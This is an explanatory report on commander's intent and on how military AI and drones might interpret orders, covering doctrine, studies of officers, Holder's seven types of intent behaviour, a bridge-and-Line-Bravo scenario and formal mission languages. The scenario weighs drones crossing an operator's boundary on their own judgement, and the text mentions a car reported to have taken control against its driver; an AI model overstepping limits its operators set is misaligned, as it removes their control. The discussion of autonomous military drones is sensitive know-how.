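# Military AI That Understands a Commander's Intent and Talks With Its Operators

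## What commander's intent is and how well people share it

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state. Commanders write it so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. Western armies have taught some form of the idea for decades, and military laboratories are now trying to extend it to machines. A person would tell an uncrewed vehicle in ordinary language what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and leave the details to the vehicle.

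Armies want AI that understands intent largely to save labour. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, described the usual ways of directing autonomous systems as either slow and laborious or very narrow in scope. In practice, a "human–robot team" consists of humans operating robots. Several people may now run a single vehicle. Armies would like one person to supervise several vehicles, but Holder doubted that anyone could steer and watch that many in detail.

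Holder's report predates large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can interpret and produce ordinary language. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the network predicts the next fragment of a text well from everything before it. They then train it further, on worked examples and on scores for good and bad answers, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. If developers connect the output to other programs, a reply can also set a route or point a camera. The operator is the person who gives a machine its tasks and supervises it, and may or may not be the commander. Older voice interfaces often required operators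 to use set phrases. A language model handles loose phrasing, but it can also give a fluent answer to an order that was too vague to determine what the machine should do.

A few researchers have measured how well officers convey intent to one another. Their results are the baseline for judging any machine that tries to do the same.

### The statement and its place in an order

In an invented example, supply trucks must cross a river before dawn, and the commander of the company guarding them sends an unarmed drone to look at the road bridge. The purpose is to let the convoy leader choose a crossing by four o'clock. The key tasks are to find out whether the bridge is intact, watch the far bank for an hour and stay out of sight. In the end state, the convoy leader knows which crossing will bear loaded trucks, and the local villagers have noticed nothing. If the bridge had collapsed, a human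 scout who knew only the task would report the collapse and return, while one who knew the purpose would go on to check the ford two kilometres downstream, even though nobody had mentioned it.

The three parts follow the US Army's 2012 planning doctrine, which Holder quotes. Current Army doctrine defines the intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and the commander's desired objectives and military end state. This definition omits key tasks, though commanders still issue them alongside the intent. A practical guide from Armchair General suggests five to seven key tasks, covering matters such as the tempo of the operation or a vital piece of ground. It ranks the end state above the other parts.

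The intent statement is part of a standard order, which has five paragraphs: Situation, Mission, Execution, Administration and Logistics, and Command and Signal. *Commanders Intent Defined* describes an older Marine Corps convention that puts the commander's own intent near the start of the Execution paragraph. The concept of operations follows it and explains how the forces will combine to do the job. The higher commander's intent goes in the Situation paragraph, so that readers can see the purpose of the whole effort.

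Some officers would drop the separate statement of commander's intent. In *Commander's Intent Redux* (2025), Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, called it a recent and wordy addition. Canadian pamphlets of 1939 and 1949 had only a paragraph headed Intention, the forerunner of today's Mission paragraph, and the staff manual of 1991 still had no heading for commander's intent. Rolls would state the purpose in the mission and then attach a purpose to every subordinate's task. Lieutenant-Colonel Jon Cox, replying to an earlier article by Rolls, had blamed poor writing instead and warned that stricter rules would reduce commanders' flexibility. Rolls doesn't measure how well subordinates understood the older orders, which weakens his historical argument. Both officers agree that subordinates need the purpose, but they disagree about where to put it and how tightly to prescribe its form.

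### Why armies use it

Whoever writes an order has to guess at conditions hours or days ahead. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, grouped armies with air traffic control and nuclear power plants as systems in which a distant supervisor works through people on the spot. Written procedures in such systems are brittle because no designer can foresee every state the system will get into. They cited a field study by Roth, Bennett and Woods of technicians working with an expert system, an early kind of AI program built on written rules. In 78 percent of cases, the correct path to a solution differed from the planned one. A related study of nuclear plants found that some operators followed the procedure by rote after it had stopped making sense, while others improvised without knowing enough to reach the goal.

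Subordinates need the commander's intent partly because they can't always call for new instructions. Radios fail, and enemies jam them. *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, from the Marine Corps Association, argues that the more likely units are to be dispersed or have poor communications, the greater the commander's duty to give them a clear intent. Communication is difficult even when the radios work because, as Shattuck and Woods pointed out, a distant commander most needs information when the people who have it are busiest.

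Armies built mission command on this reasoning. Superiors set the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. A subordinate shows disciplined initiative by departing from the plan without new orders, within set limits, to serve the intent. Holder thought this initiative was the main thing soldiers would expect of a robot that worked from intent, and that it would distinguish such a robot from one that only followed commands.

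The idea has Prussian roots. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, retells the story of a major who defended a tactical blunder by saying a superior had ordered it. Prince Frederick Charles reportedly replied that the king had promoted the major because he believed the major could tell when to disobey.

Colonel Bernd Horn, a Canadian officer, gives a modern example in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). In August 1994 the Canadian commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda received reports of mass killings in the south-east. Short of troops, the commander sent one platoon, fewer than 40 soldiers, with a simple directive to be present, restore people's confidence and check whether the reports were true. The platoon devised its own method. It patrolled so constantly, on foot and in vehicles, that the local authorities believed at least a company had arrived, and villagers began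 to come home.

One success reported by an advocate does not show how often the method works. Horn acknowledges that subordinates need training, experience and confidence that an honest mistake will not ruin them, and that some crises call for direct orders. Freedom also makes coordination harder. Shattuck and Woods warned that if every local commander adapts alone, their responses may fit together only by coincidence. The drone that leaves to inspect the ford may do exactly what its commander would want and still fly through airspace that a neighbouring unit is using.

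### Stated and unstated intent

Even a good order leaves out most of what its author wants. The order for the river reconnaissance doesn't mention hovering outside bedroom windows, but a human scout would know not to do it.

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence researchers, built a theory of command around this gap. They defined intent as an aim or purpose together with all its connotations, and divided it into explicit (stated) intent, which the commander has written or spoken, and implicit (unstated) intent, which the commander leaves unexpressed for convenience and assumes that others understand. They compared intent to an iceberg. The order and the discussion around it are the tip. Expectations from personal experience lie below the waterline, followed by those from military training and tradition, and then those from the wider culture. They defined common intent as the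 stated intent that people share plus any shared unstated intent that bears on the operation.

The proportions of the iceberg are a guess. In Stouffer and Farley, the psychologists David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski observed that there is no evidence yet that the hidden layers differ in influence in such an orderly way. They also saw a risk of circular argument. If the only sign of common intent is that command went well, common intent cannot explain good command, so it has to be measured separately.

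A second picture from Pigeau and McCann, which Stewart reproduces, helps with measuring shared intent. It starts with every possible way of carrying out a mission and removes those that law, ethics or professional standards rule out. The commander's intent is a smaller region within what remains, and it can contain several courses of action, or candidate plans. On this view, a subordinate can pick a plan the commander never thought of and still be within the intent. Armies seem to differ in how much choice they leave subordinates. David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two American writers on command, held that British orders tend to set the bounds of a problem while American orders give more guidance on how to solve it.

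Even the stated part of an intent loses detail as it passes down the chain of command. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Horn, then commanding a Canadian unit, gave the company commanders detailed orders on the situation, the likely tasks and the likely destinations. Months later Horn came across the version one platoon commander had passed on, which was three lines long: nobody knew what was happening, the troops should be ready to move, and the job might be security work anywhere.

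### What commanders write

In the early 1990s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues collected intent statements from US Army units, but later accounts disagree about how many. Holder, relying on a dissertation by Lawrence Shattuck, reports 97 statements of 21 to 484 words, most of them between 76 and 200. Stewart describes an analysis of 35, all from brigade and battalion exercises at the Army's National Training Center. Rolls also gives 35, but reports the same shortest and longest lengths as Holder. Klein may have collected 97 statements and sorted the contents of only 35, though none of the three accounts confirms this. There is less dispute that many of the statements did not follow doctrine on what to include or how to arrange it.

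Klein sorted the statements' contents under seven headings: the higher-level purpose, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, key decisions, outcomes to avoid, and constraints. By Stewart's account, 34 of the 35 statements described the desired outcome, but only eight, or 23 percent, gave the higher-level purpose. Rolls gives 19 percent, which no whole number out of 35 can produce. More than a third of the material was about the plan, which the order already set out elsewhere. The statements therefore usually omitted the higher-level purpose, the most useful part after a plan fails, and devoted much of their space to details that would no longer apply. Klein suspected that this was partly because the exercises simulated no headquarters above brigade, which left little higher purpose to report.

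Surveys elsewhere suggest that national habit plays a role too. When 76 Australian officers rated the components of an intent statement, the purpose of the mission came third of eight, and in a British survey of 103 personnel it came fourth. It came seventh in the American statements, ranked by how often each component appeared. These rankings are not directly comparable, because the Australians and British described what should go into a statement, while Klein examined what commanders had written. A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American officers whether the task, the purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. More than 80 percent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Forty percent of the Americans chose the intent, and the rest split about evenly between task and purpose.

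### Shattuck's experiment

In a study of four active-duty battalions, Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested how subordinates use statements of intent. Shattuck and Woods report that each battalion commander received a brigade order and, with the usual staff, wrote a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander, a check that armies call a back-brief.

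An investigator read all the orders and devised two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, something blocked the company from completing its specific mission, although it could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded sooner than expected and had to decide what to do next. The investigators judged that the intent statements contained enough information to guide a response in both cases. Each battalion commander said what the company commanders should do. The company commanders reasoned aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commanders then watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched their intent, and former battalion commanders watched as neutral observers.

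Four battalions, four companies each and two surprises make 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 as matches, which is 53 percent. The researchers then discounted six of those. In three, the company commander had stayed in place because of a misreading of the situation and had hit on the expected answer by luck. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the expected one, and the battalion commander had let it pass because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That leaves 11 of 32, or 34 percent. (Holder's summary has 52 and 32 percent, which the counts do not support.)

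The company commanders who matched began by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Most of those who did not match never mentioned the intent. Some made tactical errors; one, for example, ordered a move there was no time to make. Others waited for more information, overlooked information they already had, or stuck to the assigned mission while events nearby put the larger objective at risk. Sixteen people are too few to show whether consulting the intent helped or whether the better officers were simply more likely to consult it.

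Holder notes that how long a company commander had served under the battalion commander made no significant difference, although shared experience should build the unstated understanding that Pigeau and McCann describe. Some pairs also disagreed about the meaning of basic terms, such as "delay", without noticing.

The study is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the stricter figure runs from about 20 to 52 percent if we treat the 32 episodes as independent, which they were not. Stewart objected, more fundamentally, that Shattuck compared each response with the one action the battalion commander had in mind, although intent is supposed to leave room for several. On that reading, the three responses "along the right lines" were successes and only the three lucky ones should be excluded, which gives 14 of 32, or 44 percent. Some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders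 rejected may also have been within the intent, but nobody went back to check. Stewart's objection is a good one, and it means that the 34 percent measures how often subordinates did what their commander expected, while how often they stayed within the intent remains unknown. The lower figure still matters to a commander who is coordinating four companies and needs to foresee where each will be.

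### Stating priorities instead of actions

Shattuck and Woods attribute some of the trouble to how the battalion commanders wrote their intent statements. Doctrine at the time called for purpose, method and end state, and the method sections were often so specific that they described only one way to solve the problem. When an unforeseen event made a company deviate from that method, it found no guidance in those sections.

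Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, used two kinds of intent statement in a simulated law enforcement task. Some statements prescribed the actions the commander preferred. Others gave the values by which to choose between actions, such as how to weigh risk against cost. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the leader and subordinates ranked the possible courses of action, and the researchers used the correlation between their rankings to measure how similarly they interpreted the intent.

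Spearman's coefficient, the most familiar measure of this type, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of options and d is the difference between the two ranks an option receives. Suppose the bridge is down and there are four options: inspect the ford, keep watching the bridge, wait for instructions, or return. If the commander and scout agree on the first and last but swap the middle two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. A measure like this addresses part of Stewart's complaint, because a subordinate who picks the commander's second choice is no longer scored as simply wrong.

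Statements that gave the values produced closer agreement than statements that prescribed actions, and the results also supported the idea that stating values helps subordinates adapt. The study simulated police work, so it is unclear how much a real military unit would benefit. But the finding fits what Shattuck's company commanders experienced, and Holder thought that openly stated priorities might also guide a robot's choices while letting its operator see what it was likely to do. For the river reconnaissance, such a statement would put staying unseen ahead of speed, and speed ahead of sharp pictures. That ordering still applies at the ford, where an instruction to photograph the bridge from the western ridge is useless.

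## What a machine would have to understand

In October 2025 Brigadier General Travis McIntosh, deputy commander of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division, told a conference in Washington that AI would begin to help soldiers with drones "when we can fly drones by command, not by pilot", and when the drones "can understand commander's intent" (Defense One, *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’*, 2025). Launching a drone ambush at the time took four soldiers, one to fly the drone, one to stand guard, one to carry the equipment and one to set up antennas. McIntosh called this "the wrong math". A drone that understood intent would remove the need for the pilot, and perhaps for the soldier with the antennas if it no longer needed a constant radio link, but somebody would still have to carry it and stand guard.

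"Understand" and "humanlike" are both loose words that people often use for this ambition. They can mean that a machine grasps the purpose behind an order, converses as people do, or weighs choices as a person would. A machine can have any one of these abilities without the other two.

### Purpose, conversation and judgement

Understanding the purpose of an order means using that purpose to decide what the words leave open. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), another Army Research Laboratory report, gives the example of telling a robot to put a glass of water down. The robot could follow the order literally by dropping the glass or leaving it on the floor. A person would look for a table and ask only if there were no obvious place. A robot could do the same without speaking, and the operator could give the order by pressing a button.

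A machine can converse fluently without understanding purpose. In 2019 Barnes and colleagues pointed to Siri and Alexa, which were useful but had little information about the settings in which soldiers would need them. Today's language models draw on far more knowledge and converse far better, but a model can still discuss a convoy at length without receiving any reports of its position. Designers may also choose to build a machine that accepts orders in ordinary speech but has no freedom to interpret them. Major General Clair Gill, who spoke on the same panel as McIntosh, described using language models to tell a drone what to do, after which algorithms execute the instruction "in a very disciplined fashion".

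Judgement includes how much risk to run and when to break with routine. Holder borrows the term "expressives" from Gustavsson and colleagues for the part of an intent that reflects the commander's style, including attitudes to risk, force, diplomacy and ethics. Their example is a Nordic battle group that prefers to use little violence. Its own members know this without being told, but partners from other countries need it stated explicitly.

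Software can apply a person's priorities without conversing. In a case Barnes and colleagues describe, a planning program sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule just as watching the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator judges that timeliness now matters more and raises the numerical weight the program gives it, and the program revises its plan. A machine could also identify a commander's purpose correctly but pursue it at a risk the commander would never accept. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* lists interpreting intent and assessing the moral weight of consequences as separate weaknesses of AI systems.

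Armies may be better off if machines don't choose exactly as people do. Barnes and colleagues note that people rely on emotion, imagery and rules of thumb as well as logic, and make mistakes even when they have the right information. Software is more exact but takes less of the world into account. An army would presumably want a machine to follow the commander's priorities without repeating the commander's errors, but a system that learned from the commander's past decisions could pick up both.

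### The bridge and Line Bravo

Suppose the scout drone in the earlier example has found the bridge intact and the convoy leader has decided to use it. An operator sends three unarmed drones with the order, "Watch the bridge until the convoy has crossed, stay unseen, and do not pass Line Bravo." Line Bravo is drawn on the map between the bridge and the ford. The order doesn't include the reason for the line.

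Shortly before the trucks are due, the convoy leader hears that the road to the bridge is blocked and diverts them to the ford. Trees and a bend in the river hide the ford from every position on the drones' side of the line.

The diversion exposes a gap in the order, which doesn't specify what the convoy has to cross. If it means the bridge, the convoy will never meet the condition, and the drones will hover there until their batteries run low. If it means the river, the watch ends when the last truck leaves the ford, which the drones can't see.

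### Seven types of intent behaviour

Holder divided what a robot might do with an order into seven types. They range roughly from types that involve little interpretation and need only the order to types that involve a great deal of interpretation and need a large store of background knowledge. Here, a robot "knows" something if it holds it in a form its software can use. Each type's requirements build on those of the type before it, so the table lists only what each type adds.

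| Type | Example | What the machine must already know | What it must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic commands | "Go to Waypoint 1 and watch" | A list of commands, a planned route and a map reference | The exact path, given obstacles and its own capabilities |
| 2. Ambiguous references | "Go behind the parked car" | Objects on its map, or how to recognise them | Which car, and behind it from whose viewpoint |
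| 3. Performance conditions | "Go there undetected" | How terrain, buildings and weather affect movement and sight | What staying undetected requires in this place |
| 4. Determining tasks | "Search buildings in area A to identify threats" | What counts as a threat, where to look and how long to spend | Which actions will achieve the goal |
| 5. Adapting the assignment | Leaving a search to help a casualty | Priorities among tasks, the stages of the mission and its end state | That the assignment no longer fits, and what to do instead |
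| 6. Several humans | Requests from different team members | Each person's role and whose instructions take priority | Who is referring to what, and which input matters |
| 7. No regular human input | A standing role or a desired end state | The mission's goals and a model of risks and rewards | Which available task would help most now |

When drones accept only basic commands, the operator has to do most of the interpreting. The operator turns the order to watch the bridge into three positions, three camera directions and a boundary. None of these refers to the convoy, so when the trucks turn away, the drones keep filming an empty bridge.

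Drones that can resolve ambiguous references could tell the road bridge from a railway bridge beside it and work out which trucks "the convoy" meant. They might do this using earlier conversation. Holder's example is the question "Are you here yet?", which makes sense only to a listener who remembers an agreed meeting place. Drones that can also interpret performance conditions would choose their position to satisfy "stay unseen". A crude version would follow a rule such as keeping close to buildings, while a better one would work out who might be looking, from where, and what would block their view. After the diversion, these drones would still be well hidden but watching the wrong crossing.

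Many of the people building such robots meant only this by intent. Holder asked colleagues on the laboratory's research programme to define the word, and most of their answers concerned locations, speed, urgency and similar settings. By Holder's count at the time, only one reply had mentioned purpose, background knowledge or goals. Another colleague asked whether a robot that speeds up when told a task is urgent has inferred anything or simply followed a rule. If its designers anticipated the situation, observers can't tell which from its behaviour. Holder therefore wanted tests with unexpected events, like those Shattuck had used with company commanders. Holder also thought a test of intent could really begin only with the fourth type, where the robot has to determine its own tasks.

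At the bridge, a system of this fourth type would divide "watch" into specific jobs. One drone might watch the far bank, another the approach road and the third the space under the deck. The system would need a standard for when to stop searching, such as being 70 or 90 percent sure that an alley is clear. It might also adapt its reports to the listener, giving a grid reference to a headquarters and "above you, at three o'clock" to a soldier on the ground. Holder expected developers to code this knowledge into the robot as rules. A language model now gets much of the general knowledge from its training, including the fact that people can hide under bridges. It has to get local knowledge, such as the convoy's position and the reason for Line Bravo, from the order, the sensors or a person. If its assignment is still the bridge, the system will search it thoroughly even when nobody is going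 to cross there.

Only a system that can adapt its assignment would treat the convoy's turn as a reason to change the task. Holder describes a robot from another project that was ordered to go to the back door of a building and watch for people. It was slow, and the enemy ran past it along the side of the house before it arrived. The robot didn't register that this mattered, because it had been told to watch a door but not that the larger task was to report anyone who escaped. Drones with the same limitation would log the trucks leaving the bridge road as an ordinary movement. Drones that could understand that they were watching the bridge to help the convoy cross safely would report that the plan had failed and identify the ford as the new place to watch.

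Holder acknowledges that working with several humans is a separate problem, not the next level of capability. A robot can take basic commands from five people, or adapt its assignment for only one. Suppose the convoy leader radios the drones to follow the trucks to the ford, while the operator who set Line Bravo says nothing. Even the simplest drones would need a rule about whose command counts. Speech makes this harder. In a study of operating-theatre conversation that Holder cites, Koschmann and LeBaron found that an acknowledgement could come as many as three turns after the remark it answered. On a shared radio channel, "yes, go ahead" could be permission for the drones to cross the line or a reply to a truck driver.

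The last type would need a different order. An operator might tell the drones to watch the river crossings all night so that convoys can get over safely. The drones could then put one drone at each crossing from the start and send the third wherever the trucks went, without waiting for anyone to mention the diversion. People could still intervene, and the drones would still report. This type differs from the others in how long it can keep working usefully without new input, which robotics researchers call neglect tolerance. It also depends more on judgement, because the drones have to weigh the value of each task against its risks, including losing a drone. Holder excluded autonomous lethal force and thought it would require much wider reasoning.

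The numbering is only a rough guide to difficulty. Holder warned that an earlier type on the list might be harder than a later one in a particular application. For example, picking out "the parked car" in a crowded car park at night could be harder than switching between two known crossings when a tracked convoy changes route.

### How purpose and constraint come into conflict

Before the diversion, everything worth watching was on the near side of Line Bravo, so the drones could serve the purpose and respect the constraint. Afterwards they can't do both. This conflict arises only for a machine that can work out why it was watching the bridge, because drones limited to basic commands have no instruction that would send them towards the ford.

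Whether the drones should cross the line depends on why the operator drew it, and the machine can't infer that from the purpose of the watch alone. If the line keeps the drones out of a corridor that a neighbouring unit's helicopters are using, crossing it could cause a collision. If the operator drew it only because nothing beyond it mattered while the convoy was using the bridge, that reason no longer applies. If it marks the limit of radio range, the operator would lose the video when the drones crossed it, but nobody would be in danger.

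Disciplined initiative applies only within the set limits, so a human scout with the same order would probably stop at the line, report the diversion and ask what to do. Holder assumed that robots of every type could ask for clarification, but noted that a robot would first have to recognize when to ask and what to ask about. Basic-command drones would not recognize the need. More capable ones could ask if the radio worked. If an enemy had jammed it, a drone that could never cross the line would leave the convoy unwatched at the ford, while one free to cross might end up in front of a helicopter.

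### What armies ask for

Gill's disciplined drones, which carry out spoken instructions, fit the first three types. McIntosh's threshold is higher because, if "commander's intent" has its usual military meaning, the drones would need to adapt when their assignment stopped serving the purpose. Gill was describing what the Army could already do, while McIntosh was describing what it still lacked. The 101st Airborne also wants drones for more than reconnaissance. Defense One reported that its soldiers needed software to help a drone decide where to drop grenades.

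Lieutenant General Frank Donovan's Pentagon group helped launch a prize challenge for an orchestrator, software that turns one person's instructions into coordinated tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. In the announcement from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026), Donovan wanted people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in ordinary words, and to oversee the system, always understanding what it was doing and why. The results were not yet public as of November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Meanwhile, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) describes a memo that ordered a new Army command for autonomous systems and an executive to buy them.

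Jamming gives armies another reason to want machines that work from intent. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objected that even autonomous drones usually follow a rigid mission plan and can't change their tasks without a person. In his fictional reconnaissance case, drones that lose their radio link fall back on key tasks loaded before launch. Without needing any conversation during the flight, they visit listed areas in order, look for listed objects, and then fly back towards the operator until the link returns and they can report. Corbett chose key tasks because they are the easiest part of an intent to turn into machine instructions, but they are also the part most likely to go out of date. His proposal therefore handles a lost link better than a changed mission. Drones with "watch the bridge" on their list would keep watching it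 through the jamming and miss the convoy at the ford.

A British Ministry of Defence doctrine, since withdrawn, defined fully autonomous weapon systems as machines that could understand higher-level intent and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament, agreed with critics that this bar was very high and possibly unattainable, and that the definition differed from those many other states used. The ministry had begun to soften its position by July 2018, which Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) attributed largely to pressure from campaigners and members of Parliament. Seven years later, McIntosh said that AI would start to be useful once it had much the same ability to understand intent. But the British definition also required independence from human oversight, which puts it near the far end of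 Holder's scale, while a drone could meet McIntosh's threshold and still stop at Line Bravo to ask.

The Chinese military's newspaper was more cautious, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). It favoured having humans plan and AI execute, arguing that human commanders can respond to a changing situation while AI works within limits set in advance. Under that arrangement, a person would have to notice the convoy's diversion and send the drones a new plan.

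## Turning an order into goals and constraints

Flight software works on coordinates, times and yes-or-no conditions, so a person or program must translate an order such as "watch the bridge until the convoy has crossed" into those terms before a drone can act on it. Engineers have tried two approaches. One restricts the language, so that the operator writes the order in a format a computer can process. The other lets the operator speak normally and uses software to translate the words into a formal specification, usually a set of goals to pursue and constraints to respect. If the order doesn't say what the convoy must cross, a restricted format makes the operator specify it, but translation software fills it in, and the operator may never learn that there was a choice.

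### Restricting the language

Armies that trained their headquarters on computer simulations used to need rooms of people to read the staff's orders and retype them so the simulated units would move. In the early 2000s, researchers working for the US Army proposed replacing the retyping with a "battle management language", a formal command language restricted so that every valid expression has one meaning a computer can process. An influential grammar by Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb builds each order from slots: a task verb from an agreed list, who gives the order, who carries it out, what it affects, where, when it starts and ends, why, and a label that other orders can refer to.

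Suppose the convoy's crossing is already in the system as Task 12. The operator could enter a new Task 15 in which Drone 1 observes the bridge from Position A from three o'clock until Task 12 is complete. The reason would be "enable Task 12", a pointer to another task instead of a sentence. If headquarters then moved Task 12 to the ford, software could look up every task that supports it and flag that Drone 1 was watching the wrong place. This only works if the operator fills in the reason, and some reasons, such as leaving the villagers undisturbed, are not tasks.

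The international Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization adopted a version of the language for coalitions in 2014. Its successor, C2SIM, dates from 2020 and covers orders, reports and the starting situation. Its designers meant it for robots as well as simulations and headquarters software.

A subordinate must also follow rules of engagement and decisions about who may approve what, which usually arrive separately from the task order. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, blamed many failures of control on this separation. They proposed a language called RECITAL to combine Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent and Transfer of Authority. They borrowed its structure for intent from Gustavsson and colleagues, including the "expressives" that record a commander's style.

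McDermott and Folds use a Tesla as their illustration. A driver who lets the car change lanes without confirming each change has transferred authority to it. The driver expresses intent by choosing a lane-change style, from "mild" to "Mad Max", and the manual supplies the rules. In November 2021 a driver reported a crash in which the car had allegedly taken control and forced itself into the wrong lane. McDermott and Folds did not guess at the cause, but they found nothing in the manual about how to overrule a lane change that the car had started. Tesla stated separately that steering or braking always disengages the system. In the river reconnaissance, a RECITAL record would list Line Bravo next to the name of whoever may lift it, information the drone needs once the trucks turn towards the ford. RECITAL is a conceptual design with a prototype interface. It is a good list of what to record,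 but it doesn't establish that operators would record it correctly under pressure.

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California have worked on mission definitions that a vehicle can execute directly. They write a mission as a chart of goals. Each goal can end in success, in failure, or because the vehicle is about to break a constraint, and whoever writes the mission must name the next goal for each ending. Constraints can apply to the whole mission or to particular goals. In one example, an uncrewed submarine must know its own position accurately throughout the mission. It must also stay at least 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep, but only until it heads for home.

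The bridge order might look like this in the same style:

| Goal | After success | After failure | If about to break a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach hidden positions near the bridge | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Watch the bridge until the convoy has crossed it | Goal 4 | Goal 3 | Goal 3 |
| 3. Report the problem and await orders | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Return to the operator | End | Land and send position | Land and send position |

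An author can rehearse such a chart by tracing every branch by hand. A mission of five goals, none of them repeated, has at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of outcomes, and a computer can run through them all in moments. Rehearsing also reveals a gap in the table. When the trucks divert to the ford, Goal 2 has not succeeded, has not obviously failed and threatens no constraint, so the drones stay in Goal 2. An author who asked what failure would look like might add "no trucks in sight by a quarter past four". The chart requires the author to fill in a failure branch, but the author still has to imagine that the trucks might go elsewhere.

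*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) presents a three-step procedure built around these definitions. The mission's author writes it in a vocabulary that people and computers can both read, software tests it for logical coherence, and a simulation plays it out. The author then revises the mission and repeats the steps until it is ready. The paper applies the procedure to four naval scenarios: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates, and responding to a hospital ship that appears to be transmitting a warship's signals because an enemy has planted a decoy. In the last scenario, a vehicle that reacts at once attacks a friendly or neutral ship. The attack is prevented by a constraint that requires a person to confirm the ship's identity.

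The school's researchers held that nothing should be able to change a mission's meaning between the operator's approval and the vehicle's execution. The operator has to understand the version the vehicle executes, not just an earlier one that software converts into it. A language-model interface breaks this condition if the operator approves an English sentence and the drones execute a formula.

### From speech to a specification

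In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022) argued for translating ordinary language into goals and constraints because structured interfaces can become so complicated that people lose the will to work with the machine, and expert human interpreters won't always be available. They acknowledged that they had not tested whether ordinary language is easier.

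A translator for spoken orders starts with speech recognition, which turns sound into text. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* says voice control is probably the biggest challenge in the Pentagon's contest for a drone swarm orchestrator. Soldiers would rather speak than type so they can keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, but they also have to speak over engines and gunfire. Some recognition errors matter much more than others. Suppose the order is "do not pass Line Bravo". If the recogniser garbles "Bravo", the name probably won't match any line on the map, and the system can ask what was meant. If it drops "not", the order still makes sense but means the opposite.

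The system then matches the nouns to objects on its map. "Line Bravo" matches only one object, but "the bridge" may match both the road bridge and the railway bridge. The software has to choose between them, perhaps by using the fact that trucks need a road. If it chooses the wrong bridge, the drones would watch that bridge competently, and the mistake would be hard to spot because everything that follows from it is consistent.

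In the next step, extraction, the software separates the sentence's goals from its constraints. "Watch the bridge" is a goal, "until the convoy has crossed" is the condition that ends it, and "stay unseen" and "do not pass Line Bravo" are constraints. Older systems parsed grammar or chose from fixed lists. According to Strachan, in *Team Players*, the US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface used statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier wanted, while two academic systems, Word2Wave and OceanChat, used trained language models to turn instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles.

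A large language model can write the specification itself. It may use a planning language such as PDDL, which describes the objects, the possible actions and the desired result, or a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Developers can guarantee that the output is well formed by having the surrounding software block any fragment that would break the language's grammar. A well-formed specification can still be wrong, for example by naming the river when the operator meant the bridge. Strachan warned that language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions", and a model that must output something valid has to fill every gap with something. For this reason, some critics would keep ordinary language out of machine orders.

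### The bridge order in symbols

A plausible translation of the order has one goal and two constraints:

- **Goal:** watched(bridge) U crossed(convoy, bridge)
- **Constraint 1:** G ¬seen(*d*), for each drone *d*
- **Constraint 2:** G ¬beyond(*d*, Line Bravo), for each drone *d*

U means "until", G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". The goal is for at least one drone to watch the bridge until the convoy has crossed it. The constraints are that no drone is ever seen and that no drone ever passes the line.

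No planner can guarantee constraint 1. A drone cannot detect whether somebody behind a dark window has noticed it, and any position with a view of the bridge carries some risk. A planner that applied the constraint literally would keep the drones on the ground. The translator has to replace it with a limit such as an estimated chance of detection below 5 percent, and the software, its designer or the operator has to set that threshold.

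| Words in the order | Working version | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| "Watch" | At least one camera covers the deck | What to look for, and whether the banks and the underside count |
| "the bridge" | One object on the map | Little, if the match is right |
| "until the convoy has crossed" | crossed(convoy, bridge) | The possibility that the convoy crosses the river elsewhere |
| "stay unseen" | Estimated chance of detection below 5 percent | Who must not see the drones, and how much it would matter |
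| "do not pass Line Bravo" | Position stays on the near side | Almost nothing |

The translation preserves the boundary best because the boundary was already geometric. It also omits the reason for the boundary and the purpose of the watch, because the operator never stated them.

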